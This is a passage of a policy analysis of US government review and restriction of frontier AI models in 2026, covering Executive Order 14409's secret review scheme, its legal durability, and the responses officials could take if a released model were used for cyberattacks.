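Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has a different legal design. It directs agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then offer the model for the 30-day review. Officials also help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

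One clause states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Taken literally, this means a developer can skip the review and release its model without breaking any rule.

On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved partners, the first time an American company had released a frontier model that way, according to The Next Web (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

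Agencies finished the framework for these reviews in early August. The White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It was still secret on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Is it licensing in practice?

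The main argument that the review amounted to licensing came from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argued that the administration now decided what standards a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could use it. Developers had also just watched the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Conner concluded that the review was "voluntary" in name only. An AI executive told Politico anonymously that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime."

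OpenAI's limited launch differs from real licensing in that OpenAI would have broken no licensing law by releasing the model without approval. OpenAI also described the limited launch as a short-term step. The launch took place before officials had written the framework, so it is weak evidence of how the finished framework works.

Conner's argument about June is still persuasive. A request is harder to refuse two weeks after the government has shut down a competitor's product, and OpenAI complied with this one even though its chief executive plainly disliked it. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to secret and unlimited discretion, which he says could let a president give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other's. He does not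 allege that this has happened.

### Why a request is hard to challenge

A developer has little basis for a lawsuit over the review, because it has either consented by accepting or refused and not yet suffered any harm. The order also states that it creates no enforceable rights, so a company can't sue because officials took 60 days instead of 30.

Customers and competitors would instead have to prove that the government, not the developer's own judgment, caused the delay. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. The companies had their own reasons for moderating posts, and the Court rejected the challenge because the states and users who sued had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them future harm.

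A developer that could prove officials had threatened it would have a better case. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, also from 2024, the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies in order to suppress someone's speech. But the developer would have to convince the court that releasing a model is speech, and it would be suing the same government that was about to review its next model.

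The scheme is legally safe largely because it imposes no duties on developers, who don't have to submit a model, wait for the results or fix what the testers find. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could also miss risks if it is too short or its criteria are too narrow. Officials have few duties to developers, and the order doesn't require them to explain their decisions.

Secrecy makes the scheme harder to trust. The benchmark is understandably classified, since publishing it could help attackers. But the administration could publish the basic rules, such as who counts as a trusted partner and how a developer can object, without revealing how to hack anything.

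Developers also have no assurance of equal treatment. Anthropic received a binding letter, while OpenAI received a request and kept some control over its launch. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes these as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and OpenAI had not yet launched its model, but without published criteria nobody can tell whether that explains the different treatment. Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law with rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

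### Scoring the two actions

The table rates how much each feature exposed a measure to defeat in court. The features come from the earlier explanations of why pandemic measures survived or fell, except for evidence, which is added because it matters so much for AI. The June 12 order most closely matches the CDC's second eviction order, which was also a broad command based on a stretched reading of a statute. Executive Order 14409 most resembles the agriculture secretary's letters to meat plants in May 2020, which also requested cooperation while the government held a stronger power in reserve.

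| Feature | June 12 order | CDC's second eviction order | Executive Order 14409 review | Letters to meat plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory fit | High risk: remote use had not counted as an export | High risk: the CDC had little history of regulating leases | Low risk: a request needs little authority | Low risk: the letters commanded nothing |
| Breadth | High risk: all foreign nationals, and in practice all users | High risk: most of the country | Medium risk: models that officials choose by a secret test | Low risk: closed plants |
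| Evidence shown | High risk: no details in the letter | Low risk: published data and studies | High risk: classified test, unpublished framework | Medium risk: public figures on lost meat, little on workers |
| Duration | Low risk: 18 days | Medium risk: planned for two months, stopped after 23 days | Medium risk: 30 days per model, but no end to the scheme | Low risk: a few weeks |
| Who could sue | High risk: Anthropic, its foreign staff and its customers | High risk: landlords | Low risk: almost nobody | Low risk: almost nobody |

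These ratings are judgments, and adding them up would be misleading. The CDC presented far more evidence than the Commerce Department and still lost, because the majority thought the CDC lacked the power to act. So better evidence would not have saved the June order if a court had decided that remote use is not an export. The department did have one advantage over the CDC, which is that courts usually defer more on national security than on housing.

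For the voluntary review, the last row matters most. The review's secrecy would be a serious weakness in a lawsuit, but a lawsuit is unlikely. The scheme is therefore durable, but not necessarily fair or effective. The letters to meat plants had the same legal strength, and they worked on companies that already wanted to reopen.

### A worked choice

Suppose a developer releases a model to the public, and a week later criminals are using it to hack hospitals and water utilities. The model's weights are still on the developer's servers. Officials are considering four responses.

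| Response | Time until it has an effect | Reach | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy defensive work | Days if contracts are ready, otherwise weeks | Any network whose owner accepts help, against any model | Low |
| Issue a narrow order | Hours | The named model, while the developer controls every copy | Medium to high |
| Add a contract condition | Weeks | Products the government buys | Low if it applies equally to all vendors |
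| Ask Congress for a law | Weeks at best, probably months | Every developer the law covers | Low once the law passes |

The government should start buying defensive work immediately, because the work is useful even if officials have misjudged the model. Executive Order 14409 already promises this help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but it provides no new money. Attackers need only one unrepaired network, and small utilities may need weeks to install repairs.

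An order is the only response that could slow the attacks on the first day. Officials could learn from what happened in June and limit the order to the dangerous function. The developer could then keep serving customers if it blocked the hacking requests. The standoff with Anthropic ended in a similar way. The order should expire after 14 days and give the developer written reasons. It should exempt defenders and the developer's engineers from the start, because those exemptions took two weeks in June.

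Such an order would still depend on export law. An order covering only users in China and Russia would fit the regulation on military intelligence much better, but criminals can disguise their location, and some of them are Americans. An order covering all foreign users would reach more attackers but be easier to challenge. Neither version would give the department clear power over Americans. In practice, the government would be relying on the developer to apply the filter to everyone, as Anthropic did.

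A contract condition would come too late for this attack, but it could help with the next one if agencies required every AI vendor to report a serious bypass within a day and fix it by a set deadline. Vendors would probably accept that term because it concerns the security of their own products.

Officials who expect the danger to outlast an order should ask Congress for a law on the order's first day. But if Congress considers the power and does nothing, a court may count that against a later order, as the Supreme Court did in the eviction case. Congress's silence would hurt a long restriction anyway, though, and an early request at least shows that officials did not mean to govern by renewing two-week orders.

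The best combination is probably to pay for repairs at once, ask the developer to block the hacking requests, and issue the order only if the developer refuses or cannot do so within a day. If the weights are already public, nearly all the effort should go into repairs. Before signing an order, officials should also spend a few hours testing rival models on the same hacking tasks. If those models can do them, restricting one company would mainly send the criminals to its competitors.
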